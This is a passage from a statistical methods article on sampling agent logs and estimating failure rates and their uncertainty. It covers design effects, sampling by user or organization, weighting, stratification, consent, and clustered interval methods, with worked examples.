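The additional 1,600 questions needed to reach 13,621 would have to come from new subjects, for a total of about 16 subjects, because the calculation keeps the number of questions per subject at 859. Adding more questions in the same 14 subjects wouldn't be enough. With an ICC of 0.036, 14 subjects can't provide more than about 390 independent observations, which is fewer than the 432 needed.

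Fourteen clusters are also too few to estimate an ICC well, and Kotawala presents the result as a sensitivity analysis. The result was fairly stable when the subjects were resampled, with at least five pairs unresolved in 99.9% of resamples. But it depends on how the questions are grouped. Nine pairs were unresolved when the questions were grouped by difficulty, and four when they were grouped at random. The correction is appropriate only if the 14 subjects represent a wider range of subjects. If the claim is about those 14 alone, variation between subjects adds no uncertainty, because every cluster is in the sample.

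### From a target margin to a sample size

To plan an audit, the auditor starts with the expected failure rate p and the margin e that the decision requires. The effective sample size needed is

n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e².

For a failure rate of 10% and a margin of ±2 points, the required sample size n₀ is 865. If the failure rate is uncertain, the auditor should use the highest plausible value below 50%, which gives the largest sample.

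A margin in percentage points can be useless for a rare failure, because a margin of ±2 points is twice as large as a rate of 1%. A margin set as a fraction of the rate works better. Estimating a rate of 1% to within half its value takes about 1,520 effective observations, and a rate of 0.1% takes about 15,350.

An auditor who can draw sessions at random from the complete log and wants to describe only that log needs to read n₀ sessions. For a short log, the number falls to n₀ / (1 + n₀/N), where N is the number of sessions in the log, so 738 sessions are enough for a log of 5,000.

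If the auditor draws users, or wants to make a claim about users outside the log, the next step is to take ρ from a pilot sample, then repeat the calculation with a value near the top of its interval. For a sample of users with m sessions each,

number of sessions = n₀ × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

number of users = number of sessions / m.

For the target of ±2 points, rounding up to whole users gives the following.

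| Sessions per user | Users and sessions at ρ = 0.05 | Users and sessions at ρ = 0.18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 865 users, 865 sessions | 865 users, 865 sessions |
| 5 | 208 users, 1,040 sessions | 298 users, 1,490 sessions |
| 10 | 126 users, 1,260 sessions | 227 users, 2,270 sessions |
| 20 | 85 users, 1,700 sessions | 192 users, 3,840 sessions |

The audit needs more than n₀ρ users no matter how many sessions it reads from each, which means at least 44 users at ρ = 0.05 and 156 at ρ = 0.18. Near that minimum, reducing the number of users means reading many more sessions. At ρ = 0.18, going from 10 to 20 sessions per user removes 35 users but adds 1,570 sessions. Five sessions per user is a reasonable starting point for these values of ρ, though the best number depends on how much effort it takes to add a user compared with reading another session.

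The auditor then has to check the plan against actual use. In the Copilot data, the median user ran two sessions in the week, so a plan for ten sessions per user would need a longer period, or most users would have fewer than ten. Once the auditor knows roughly how many sessions each user can supply, they can replace m with Σm²/Σm in the formula for the number of sessions, then divide the result by the ordinary mean number of sessions per user to get the number of users.

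If the audit samples organizations first, the three-level design effect replaces the simpler one, and the sample needs a minimum number of organizations. With ρₒ = 0.05, estimating the failure rate for organizations outside the log to within ±2 points requires a sample of at least 44 organizations. A vendor with 25 customers can't reach that precision by reading more logs, but it can estimate the failure rate for those 25 customers as precisely as it likes.

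## Listing the units and drawing the sample

An auditor can sample only units that can be listed from the log. For its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic could list individual tool calls on its public API, but not sessions. In Claude Code, its own coding agent, it could follow a session from start to finish.

The API data covered thousands of customers, so Anthropic could see what agents do in many fields. Software engineering made up nearly half of all tool calls, and only 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Each call came with the instructions and conversation that preceded it, which gave some context for classifying it. But Anthropic couldn't see how experienced a user was or tell whether some actions, such as financial trades, were real or simulated.

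In Claude Code, Anthropic could measure how people's habits change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in around 9%. Measuring these changes requires a history for each account, and the results cover only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. An auditor with the same two sources could estimate a step failure rate across all customers and a session failure rate for Claude Code, but not a session failure rate across all customers.

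### Where a unit begins and ends

Logging software usually gives each session an identifier, but a user may leave a session open overnight and continue the next morning. Suppose a log has 1,000 sessions by identifier, of which 100 contain a failure and 200 have one overnight break. If the auditor starts a new session after each break, the log has 1,200 sessions. The failure rate then falls from 10% to 8.3%, provided each session that contained a failure still yields exactly one that does. Either rule can be reasonable, but the auditor has to choose one before the draw and keep it for every release.

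Commits, the saved changes to a codebase, are not a good substitute for sessions because one session can lead to several commits, and several sessions can contribute to the same commit. *SWE-chat* could match only 47.7% of its sessions unambiguously to committed lines of code.

Many agents also start other agents, called *subagents*, to handle part of the work. In *SWE-chat*, this happens in 48% of Claude Code sessions. Tang and colleagues fold a subagent's output into the turn of the agent that started it, which makes sense for a session rate because the user experiences one session. An auditor who draws from a folder of transcripts has to check whether subagents have their own files. If they do, a session with four subagents has five files and therefore five chances of being selected.

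A list of all sessions active at any time in the audit period over-represents long ones, because they are more likely to overlap with the period. If the period is one day, a session that lasts three days is nearly four times as likely to be listed as one that lasts an hour (it can start at any point in 96 hours, compared with 25). Listing only the sessions that start during the period avoids this, provided the auditor lets the last ones finish before judging them.

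User histories have a similar problem. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot, was designed to follow people from their first conversation, but the logs did not mark which conversation was first. The study therefore excluded everyone who appeared in the first three months of data and treated the rest as new. An existing user who took a break throughout those months would still count as new.

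Accounts don't always correspond to people. If five colleagues share an account and run four sessions each, with an independent 10% chance of failure per session, each colleague has a 34% chance of at least one failure, but the account has an 88% chance. The opposite error occurs when one person appears as several users. WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, identifies visitors by technical traces. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) describes WildChat metadata that include a scrambled IP address and a request header but no account. A person who connects from home and from work could therefore look like two users. Counting one person twice lowers the user failure rate. It also makes the interval too narrow, because the auditor treats related sessions as independent.

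The audit also needs a rule for automated accounts, because one scheduled job can run more sessions in a night than a person does in a year. *SWE-chat* filters out data that appear to come from bots. Anthropic's report on coding expertise covers only interactive sessions and notes that this excludes a substantial share of activity. An audit of what users experience can reasonably leave out automated sessions, but an audit of everything the agent does should include them, preferably as a separate group with its own failure rate.

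Public datasets rarely name the company behind a session, so researchers use repositories in place of organizations. A company with thirty repositories may use the same tools and instructions in all of them, so treating them as thirty independent organizations overstates the precision of the results. A popular open-source repository may have contributors from dozens of companies, which are then counted as one organization. A vendor that audits its own agent can usually do better by grouping sessions by customer contract.

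### Units missing from the list

Some sessions never reach the list at all, such as the abandoned ones that *SWE-chat* misses. Let a be the share of all sessions that are missing, p the failure rate among the captured ones and q the failure rate among the missing ones. Then

true session failure rate = (1 − a)p + aq.

In *SWE-chat*, 12.5% of sessions have a success rating below 50. If a tenth of all sessions were missing from the dataset and every missing session would have rated below 50, the true share would be 21%. If three-tenths were missing, it would be 39%. Drawing more sessions from the dataset wouldn't reduce this error, because the missing sessions can't enter the sample.

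The missing sessions are probably spread unevenly across users. In Anthropic's expertise data, 19% of novices' sessions that ran into trouble ended in failure without a line of code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A list built from commits would leave out many such sessions and understate the agent's failure rate for novices. A company can check its list against an independent count, such as the number of sessions in its billing records.

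A list of steps can also have gaps. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, extracted agents' actions from 559 *SWE-chat* sessions stored in four incompatible formats. Some agents edit files through shell commands, so the file name appears only in the command text. Until the extraction software could read those commands, one family of agents seemed never to touch documentation. Another fix, for tool results stored in an unexpected format, recovered nine sessions and 4,358 events.

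Gao and Chen also excluded transcripts larger than 25 MB. Such limits are practical, but they give the longest sessions no chance of selection. An auditor who sets one should publish how many sessions it removes and what share of all steps they contain.

### Five designs for one log

The earlier example week had 900 light users, with 2 sessions of 10 steps each, and 100 heavy users, with 20 sessions of 50 steps each. The users belonged to 20 companies, each with the same mix of light and heavy users. The table shows the chance that a given session enters the sample under five designs, each producing about 200 verdicts.

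| Design | Chance for a given session | Light user's session | Heavy user's session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 random steps | roughly 200 × steps in the session / 118,000 | 1.7% | 8% |
| 200 random sessions | 200 / 3,800 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| All sessions of 53 random users | 53 / 1,000 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 91 random users, up to 4 sessions each | 91 / 1,000 × sessions read / sessions run | 9.1% | 1.8% |
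| 5 random companies, 18 users in each, up to 4 sessions per user | 5 / 20 × 18 / 50 × sessions read / sessions run | 9.0% | 1.8% |

If the auditor draws steps at random, the heavy users' sessions are about five times as likely to be selected as the light users' sessions. A cap of four sessions per user reverses that ratio. The auditor can correct for either imbalance by recording each session's selection probability and weighting the session by the inverse of that probability.

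**Sampling steps at random** gives every step the same chance of selection, so the sample estimates the step failure rate directly. But it selects sessions in proportion to their length, so it overstates the session failure rate if long sessions fail more often. In the earlier mix, nine in ten sessions had 13 tool calls and failed 2.6% of the time, while the other tenth had 319 calls and failed 47% of the time. The true session failure rate was 7%. Of 1,000 random calls, about 268 would come from short sessions and 732 from long ones. About 35% of the calls would come from failed sessions, five times the true session rate.

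Weights of one over length correct this. The short sessions' calls count for 268/13, or 20.6, and the long sessions' calls for 732/319, or 2.3, which restores the ratio of nine to one. In general, let session j have Lⱼ steps out of a total of L, and let yⱼ be 1 if it failed and 0 if not. A random step comes from session j with probability Lⱼ/L, so on average

weighted failures per draw = Σ (Lⱼ/L) × (yⱼ/Lⱼ) = (number of failed sessions) / L

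total weight per draw = Σ (Lⱼ/L) × (1/Lⱼ) = (number of sessions) / L.

Dividing the weighted failures by the total weight gives the session failure rate. The correction reduces the effective sample size, because the 732 calls from long sessions supply only a tenth of the weight. It also can't account for sessions without tool calls, which had no chance of being selected.

Random steps also take a lot of work to review. Many failures make sense only in the context of earlier or later steps, so the reviewer often has to read the whole session to judge one call. In this mix, the session containing a random call has 237 calls on average, compared with 43.6 for a random session. The reviewer reads more than five times as much and judges only one call, although the same reading would be enough to judge the session and all its other steps.

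Long sessions are hard for any reviewer. Tang and colleagues made them fit by cutting the middle out of long agent turns, keeping 5,000 characters per turn in short sessions but only 500 in very long ones. Anthropic's expertise report warns that some sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. Drawing single steps makes most sense when the failure is visible in the call itself, as with a malformed command, or when the log has no sessions to draw.

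In a random sample of sessions, reviewers read each chosen session in full. They can estimate the session failure rate from this sample, and the step failure rate as well if they mark the failing steps. This isn't enough to estimate the user failure rate, because reviewers see only some of each user's sessions and can't tell whether the others went well.

A sampling scheme can give conversations unequal chances of selection. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* drew about 1,000 random conversations from each day, 175,061 in total. This suits a study of change over time, but a conversation on a busy day was less likely to be selected than one on a quiet day. Estimating an overall rate therefore requires weighting each day's result by that day's share of the traffic.

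**Reviewing all sessions of random users** is the only one of the five designs that directly supports estimates of the step, session and user failure rates. The workload is unpredictable because it depends on how many heavy users the auditor draws. With 100 users from the example week, reviewers would read 380 sessions on average, but the number could easily range from 280 to 480.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* drew a second sample of this kind. It took about 250 random users for each number of active days, from 1 day up to 50 or more, and included all their conversations. The sample contained 812,650 conversations from 11,905 users, an average of 68 each. Random selection from all users would have produced far fewer people with 40 active days. But because the sample over-represents heavy users, its raw averages don't describe the typical user.

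Another option is to sample users first, then sessions from each user. Limiting the number of sessions per user makes the workload predictable. Reviewers read whole sessions, and the results can be used to estimate a weighted session failure rate and the average of users' individual session failure rates. They can't be used to directly count the users who had at least one failure, because reviewers don't read all of the heavy users' sessions.

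**Drawing organizations, then users, then sessions** supports the same rates as drawing users and then sessions, plus an average over organizations. It is often the only practical choice if each customer has to grant access to its logs. Reviewers also have fewer codebases to learn. However, estimates are less precise because the sample contains few organizations. None of the five designs directly supports the organization failure rate, which would require reading every session of the chosen organizations.

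*READY or Not* (2026), a method for deciding whether an enterprise agent is ready to deploy, requires the sampling unit to match the unit that the deployment claim covers. It keeps repeated runs of one task together and preserves the grouping of cases by customer, account or site. The matching rule is sound for claims about future customers, but it is stricter than necessary for describing an existing log, where auditors can sample one unit and report on another by using weights.

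### The best number of sessions per user

Once the auditor has decided to draw users and then sessions, the best number of sessions per user depends on costs. Let c₁ be the cost of adding a user, which includes getting permission and learning about the project, and c₂ the cost of reading one session. A sample of k users with m sessions each costs

k(c₁ + mc₂),

and from the design effect, the variance of its failure rate is

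(σ²/k) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

For a fixed budget, the best m is the one that minimizes the product of cost and variance. The number of users cancels out of that product, which leaves

σ² × (c₁ρ + c₂(1 − ρ) + mc₂ρ + c₁(1 − ρ)/m).

The term mc₂ρ grows with m, while c₁(1 − ρ)/m shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

best m = √((c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

If adding a user takes 30 minutes and reading a session takes 10, the best number of sessions per user is about 4 at ρ = 0.18 and 7 or 8 at ρ = 0.05. The next table gives the total working time needed to reach the earlier target, a margin of ±2 percentage points at a failure rate of 10%.

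| Sessions per user | Hours at ρ = 0.05 | Hours at ρ = 0.18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 577 | 577 |
| 2 | 379 | 426 |
| 4 | 291 | 390 |
| 5 | 277 | 397 |
| 8 | 268 | 449 |
| 20 | 326 | 736 |

Small departures from the best number of sessions per user make little difference. Reading five sessions per user costs at most 4% more than the best plan in either column, so five is a reasonable choice when ρ is uncertain. Reading one session per user, or twenty, is much more wasteful.

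If all the logs are in one database and adding a user takes no extra time, the auditor should read one session from each user. If a model does the reading and c₂ falls to a tenth of a minute, the best number of sessions per user at ρ = 0.18 rises to 37. Few users run that many sessions in a week, so in practice the model would read every session from the chosen users.

The same reasoning extends to organizations. With a cost of c₀ for adding an organization, and the variances σ²ₒ, σ²ᵤ and σ²ₛ for organizations, users and sessions,

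best number of users per organization = √((c₀/c₁) × σ²ᵤ/σ²ₒ)

best number of sessions per user = √((c₁/c₂) × σ²ₛ/σ²ᵤ).

These variances were 0.0045, 0.009 and 0.0765 in the earlier nested-model example. If adding an organization takes four hours and the time needed per user and per session stays the same, the best plan is 4 users per organization and 5 sessions per user. A margin of ±2 points would then require 102 organizations and about 950 hours of work. Many vendors don't have that many customers, and those that do may choose a wider margin.

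### Large organizations

Drawing steps at random selects sessions in proportion to their size as a side effect, but an auditor can also select by size deliberately. Giving every organization an equal chance of selection works poorly when a few account for much of the use. AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests that Gao and Chen also studied, is an extreme example. After filtering, its curated subset has 33,097 pull requests from about 2,800 repositories, and 8,911 of them come from a single repository. An auditor who drew a tenth of the repositories at random would miss that one nine times out of ten. If the draw did include it, each of its pull requests would have a weight of ten, and together they would outweigh the rest of the sample several times over.

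With *sampling in proportion to size*, an organization's chance of selection is proportional to its number of sessions. Suppose an auditor wants 10 organizations from a log of 50,000 sessions, and the largest organization has 12,000 of those sessions. Its chance would be 10 × 12,000/50,000, or 240%, which is impossible. The auditor therefore includes it with certainty and draws the other nine in proportion to their share of the remaining 38,000 sessions. An organization with 1,000 sessions then has a chance of 9 × 1,000/38,000, or about 24%. If another organization's chance still exceeds 100%, the auditor includes it with certainty too and recalculates.

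Reviewers then read 20 random sessions from each of the nine. For a company with N sessions, a given session's chance is

(9N/38,000) × (20/N) = 180/38,000 = 0.47%.

N cancels, so sessions from small and large companies have the same chance of being selected. Reading 57 sessions from the largest company gives its sessions that chance too, so the session failure rate needs no weights. The largest company is always in the sample, but the estimate still depends on which of its sessions reviewers read.

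*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares ways to estimate the failure rate of code models. It caps the inclusion probability of large units by setting it to min(1, n × rᵢ), where rᵢ reflects how strongly the design favors unit i. The paper gives the expected sample size as n, which is correct only if no unit's probability has to be capped. Otherwise the expected size is less than n unless the auditor redistributes the excess probability to other units.

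A measure of size can also be out of date or too broad. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) uses language models to sort administrative texts into research and non-research, and weights the texts by dollar amount. It drew texts in proportion to their dollars and took the largest ones with certainty, including all those for the 71 largest research grants and commitments. But 39 of the proportional draws contained none of the dollars the study was measuring. An auditor who draws companies in proportion to last year's use would have a similar problem if some had stopped using the agent.

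### Strata and flagged sessions

In a *stratified sample*, the auditor divides the list into groups and draws a separate sample from each. Stratifying by product ensures that the sample includes enough sessions from each small product to estimate its rate separately. Stratifying by length can also make the overall rate more precise. In the mix of 13-call and 319-call sessions, a simple random sample of 400 sessions has a margin of ±2.5 points. Drawing exactly 360 short and 40 long sessions lowers it to ±2.1. Drawing 296 short and 104 long sessions lowers it to ±1.9, because the long sessions' outcomes are harder to predict. The 64 additional long sessions take much more time to read, however, so the 360/40 split may be the better choice.

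It is safe to stratify sessions by length because the weights restore each stratum's true share of the log, although length is a poor basis for comparing releases.

To correct for strata sampled at different rates, the auditor needs to save the number of units in each one. Gao and Chen stratified their *SWE-chat* sample by agent and by four bands of session length, and drew more sessions from the less common agents. They could not recover from the published index how many sessions the full dataset had in each length band, so they could correct for agent but not for length. In the raw data, 60.5% of the agents' interactions with documentation involved instructions for agents or the agents' own notes. The share was 55.1% after the correction for agent and 54.7% with equal weight per session. For reading and searching alone, the share was 57.4% in the raw data and about 50% after weighting,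 so whether these files made up a majority depended on the weighting.

Failures are often rare, so an auditor can read mainly the sessions that a model has flagged, provided they also read some unflagged sessions and know the probability of selection in each group. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of what companies write about AI in their filings, used this approach in a pilot of 2,000 passages. Reviewers checked 120 of the 223 passages that the models had classified as positive, 21 of the 37 others with at least one positive vote, and 59 of the 1,740 with none.

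The unflagged group has the greatest effect on precision. In an audit of sessions with the same numbers, each flagged session would represent 1.9 sessions, and each session without a vote would represent 29.5. One failure among the 59 reviewed sessions without a vote would add as much to the estimated total as 16 failures among the flagged sessions. If reviewers found no failures among those 59, the true number in the unflagged group could still be large. An auditor should therefore not spend almost the whole budget on flagged sessions.

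The raw figures from such a sample can mislead. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that extend an agent. Skills with scripts made up 40% of the sample but only 11.5% of all skills. Weighting the sample to correct for this lowered the share of skills with a vulnerability from 38.7% to 27.3%.

An auditor who oversamples by several features needs to know the inclusion probability for each combination of them. After its pilot, *The AI Disclosure Paradox* drew 800 more passages across 150 combinations of model verdict, period, type of filing and sector, and kept the inclusion probability for each combination. To reuse 200 passages that reviewers had already checked, it removed them from the list before the new draw and gave them a weight of one, so they represent only themselves and the new sample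 represents everything else. An auditor can treat a pilot sample the same way, provided the definition of failure hasn't changed.

In some audits, a model scores every session and people check some of the scores. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that varying the chance of human review across strata saves the most work when the model predicts human ratings well in some strata and poorly in others. For agents, this might mean checking few of the model's verdicts on malformed commands and many on whether the agent oversold its work.

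### Consent and privacy

Drawing users requires more personal data than drawing sessions, because several sessions from one person reveal more than the same number from different people. Auditors only need to know which sessions share a user, so a random code can replace the name. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* used software to remove details such as email addresses, identified users only by anonymous codes, and published figures only for groups of more than 200 users.

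Replacing a person's name with a code doesn't hide what they write about themselves. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan contributed their complete conversation histories and could later withdraw them. A script on each participant's device removed names and contact details before the upload. But people also mentioned workplaces, life events and other people, which no automatic method removes reliably, according to the study. Agent logs can also contain passwords and access keys, which *SWE-chat* removes with a separate tool.

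Asking for consent also changes who is in the sample. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) paid 300 people from a recruitment platform to donate their data, including $5 for their conversations. Participants needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, and averaged 461. Data like these are valuable for studying how habits develop, but the probability that each volunteer was included is unknown, so weights can't make the sample represent all users.

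Auditors do better to draw users at random before asking permission. They can then publish the refusal rate and compare the number of sessions run by users who agreed and users who refused. If people who had bad experiences are more likely to refuse, the audit will still underestimate the failure rate. If a user later withdraws, the audit loses all of that user's sessions, which can noticeably change a small sample.

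Minimum group sizes protect privacy but can hide failures that affect only a few customers. In its API study, Anthropic excluded groups of similar actions that came from too few customers. The same rule in an audit could hide a tool that breaks at a single company. An auditor can apply the minimum to published figures while reviewing small groups internally and informing the affected company.

Getting permission also adds to the time needed to include each user. If it raises that time from 30 minutes to two hours, the best number of sessions per user rises from about 4 to 7 at ρ = 0.18, and from 7 or 8 to 15 at ρ = 0.05. Strict consent rules therefore favor asking fewer people for more of their sessions, which makes each refusal a greater loss and each participant easier to identify.

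## Computing the rate and its uncertainty

When the reviewers have finished, each sampled session has a weight w (one over its inclusion probability), a number of failures y, and a count x of whatever the rate has in its denominator. For a session failure rate, x is 1, and y is 1 if the session failed and 0 if it didn't. For a step failure rate, x is the number of steps in the session and y is the number of failing ones. The estimate in both cases is

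R̂ = Σwy / Σwx,

where the sums run over the sampled sessions. The documentation for a common survey-analysis program, SAS's *The SURVEYMEANS Procedure*, gives the same formula with extra indices for strata and clusters. If all sessions had the same chance of selection, the weights cancel.

### A denominator that depends on the draw

In a simple random sample of 400 sessions, the denominator of the session failure rate is always 400. If the auditor instead draws 100 users from the example week and reads all their sessions, the denominator averages 380 but varies with the number of heavy users in the sample.

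A sample with many heavy users has more sessions and also more failures, so the failure rate varies proportionally less than the number of failures. In the example, the rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Dividing the standard error of the number of failures, about 8, by the 380 sessions gives 2.1 points, which is too high because it treats the number of sessions as fixed.

To get the correct figure, the auditor can rewrite the rate as a ratio of two averages over users. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) does this for the click-through rate of a website, which becomes clicks per user divided by page views per user. Page views by the same person are not independent, but users are. For an audit, let Yᵢ be user i's weighted failures and Xᵢ the user's weighted count. A first-order Taylor expansion then gives

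R̂ − R ≈ Σ(Yᵢ − RXᵢ) / ΣXᵢ.

This step is called *linearization*, or the delta method. It replaces a ratio, whose variance is awkward, with a sum over users. Each user's contribution is a residual, eᵢ = Yᵢ − R̂Xᵢ, which is the number of failures the user had beyond what the overall rate predicts. With k users,

variance of R̂ ≈ k/(k − 1) × Σeᵢ² / (ΣXᵢ)².

The approximation becomes more accurate as the number of users grows. Deng, Knoblich and Lu tested it on the ratio of two averages in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (2018). Their 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 94% of the time with 20 observations per group, and about 95% with 200. But their simulated data had little skew, and an audit in which a few users run most of the sessions probably needs more users for the approximation to be as accurate.

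### Variance across the units drawn first

The variance formula uses only user totals, even if the rate is per step. If the auditor samples users and then sessions from each user, a user's total depends on which sessions the auditor drew. Differences between users' totals therefore already include the chance variation from sampling sessions, and a separate term for it would count it twice.

The general rule is to compute the variance across the units drawn first, whatever unit the rate counts. Verma calls this method "comparison among primary selections" in *Sampling Errors in Household Surveys*, a United Nations manual. If the auditor draws organizations first, the residuals are summed within each organization, so a sample of 12 organizations provides 12 numbers for estimating the variance, even if it contains 100,000 steps. The degrees of freedom, which set the multiplier for the interval,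 also depend on the units drawn first. SAS computes them as the number of clusters minus the number of strata.

An organization that was certain to be in the sample is an exception, because chance played no part in its selection. The auditor should treat it as its own stratum, with its users or sessions as the first units drawn.

The formula also assumes that the sampled users are a small share of all users. If the auditor sampled half the users in a log and wants to describe only that log, the formula overstates the variance.

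### Five users with ten sessions each

Suppose an auditor draws five users at random and reads ten sessions from each. All sessions have equal weight, so the auditor can set each weight to 1.

| User | Failures | Expected at 20% | Residual | Residual squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
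| Total | 10 | 10 | 0 | 34 |

The estimated failure rate is 10/50, or 20%. If the 50 sessions were independent, the standard error would be √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from 9% to 31%.

With users as clusters, the variance is 5/4 × 34/50², or 0.017, so the standard error is 13 points. Five users leave four degrees of freedom, for which the t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96. The interval is 20% ± 36 points, or −16% to 56%.

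Reading more sessions from the same users wouldn't narrow the interval. If the auditor read 100 sessions from each of the five users and found the same five failure rates, the standard error would still be 13 percentage points. Sampling fifty users with the same spread of rates, and reading ten sessions from each, would give a standard error of 4.1 points and an interval from 12% to 28%.

The negative lower end shows that the method doesn't suit this sample. A symmetric interval is appropriate when errors are roughly normal, but with five users and a low failure rate they are skewed. The standard error is also unreliable, because one user contributes 25 of the 34 in the sum of squares. Without that user, the estimated rate would be 7.5% and its standard error under 5 points. Cutting the interval off at zero doesn't solve the problem, because it would still include a failure rate of exactly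 zero, which the ten observed failures rule out.

### Clustered standard errors in model evaluation

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this correction to benchmarks for language models, where several questions often concern the same passage of text. For scores s with mean s̄ and n questions in all, Miller's formula is

clustered variance = unclustered variance + (1/n²) Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

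where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. If questions in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the variance rises. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Unclustered standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
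| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP (questions about passages) | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (math questions in several languages) | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. DROP and RACE-H both contain questions about passages, but their corrections differ greatly, so an auditor can't infer the size of the correction from the kind of clustering. Miller recommends publishing the number of clusters beside the number of questions, which would be just as useful in an audit.

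The formula suits these benchmarks, which have hundreds of clusters, better than it suits a small audit. It leaves out the factor k/(k − 1), and Miller uses the multiplier 1.96. Neither choice matters for 250 clusters. For the five users, the formula gives a standard error of 11.7 points instead of 13, and the resulting interval, −3% to 43%, is much too narrow at the top.

### Resampling whole users

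The *cluster bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty by simulation. The auditor draws five users with replacement from the original five, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and includes all of a user's sessions each time that user is drawn. The auditor then computes the failure rate for this sample, repeats the process thousands of times, and uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the interval.

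*ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, resamples tasks 10,000 times, treating them as the clusters because repeated runs of a task had an ICC of 0.48 in a pilot. It averages the tasks' success rates, giving each task equal weight. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) instead recomputes a pooled ratio, total errors divided by total cases, for each resample. The two approaches agree if all clusters are the same size. Otherwise, the auditor has to recompute the rate that the audit will publish for each resample.

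For the five users, the cluster bootstrap gives an interval from 2% to 46%. This interval can't go below zero, but it is still too narrow. Five users can form only 126 different resamples, and about a third of the random draws leave out user 4. No resample can include a user unlike the five in the data, such as one for whom the agent fails every time.

*Certified Selective Automation* resamples 10 to 100 tasks. It describes its method as an approximation and checks it by simulation and on held-out data. Resampling can be unreliable even with 20 clusters when failures are rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether a prompt's framing changed how often models complied with harmful requests. The standard test gave a p-value of 0.025, but resampling the 20 items gave 0.18. The effect had the same direction in 99.5% of resamples, but in a few resamples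 the outcome hardly varied, which made the standard errors unstable.

The resampling method also has to match the claim. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a paper on leaderboards, resamples coding tasks in three ways. It draws from all tasks when tasks are independent, draws within each repository when the mix of repositories is fixed, and shifts all of a repository's tasks together when those tasks share repository effects. An auditor can likewise resample within each customer to describe 25 existing customers, but must resample the customers themselves to make a claim about future ones.

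### Beta-binomial models

A third approach is to fit the beta-binomial model, which gives each user a separate failure probability and was also used to estimate the ICC. A Bayesian version starts with prior distributions for the overall rate and the spread between users, updates both with the data, and reports the range that contains 95% of the resulting probability for the overall rate.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this beta-binomial model against standard methods. The CLT is the central limit theorem, the basis for the usual standard-error formulas. The researchers drew 100 true success rates, simulated 200 datasets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals from the usual formula contained it only 92.5%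 of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. When questions were clustered, only the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every size, and intervals from clustered standard errors had too little coverage when there were few data.

The simulations somewhat favor the model because their clustered data came from the same kind of model, but it still did well when Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from other distributions. Their prior for the spread of the true rates is a larger concern for audits. They write the beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ), where θ is the overall rate, and give d an exponential prior with mean 1. The ICC is 1/(d + 1), so under this prior its median is 0.59 and it has only a 2% chance of being below 0.2. That might suit questions about a shared passage, but the plausible range for sessions in a repository was 0.05 to 0.2.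 The data outweigh the prior when there are many users, but not when there are only five, and the auditor should then choose a prior that fits the pilot sample.

For the five users, the priors of Bowyer and colleagues give an interval from about 8% to 55%.

The beta-binomial model estimates the average of users' failure rates, so it isn't suitable for estimating a pooled rate if heavy and light users have different failure rates.

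### Correcting the interval for few users

Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for clustered yes-or-no data. Survey statisticians do have one, and Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, tested it on texts grouped by author. It replaces n in a better interval for proportions with an effective sample size, which it then shrinks again to allow for the small number of clusters:

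n* = effective sample size × (1.96/t)²,

where t is the multiplier for the number of clusters minus one. The *Wilson interval* with this n* is

(n*p̂ + z²/2 ± z√(n*p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)) / (n* + z²), with z = 1.96.

The interval always stays between 0% and 100%, and its center is closer to 50% than the estimate is. For the five users, the ICC is 0.42, the design effect is 4.8 and the effective sample size is 10.4. The second correction halves the effective sample size to 5.2, about one observation per user. The resulting interval runs from 4% to 62%.

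Anglin simulated 2,000 people with 60 texts each, an accuracy of 90% and an ICC of about 0.1, then drew samples of 5 to 50 people. This resembles an audit with a 10% failure rate. When people supplied about 30 texts each, an interval that ignored the clustering contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. With 20 people, the *Agresti–Coull interval*, which is similar to Wilson's, contained the true rate 93.0% of the time with the effective sample size alone and 94.7% with both corrections.

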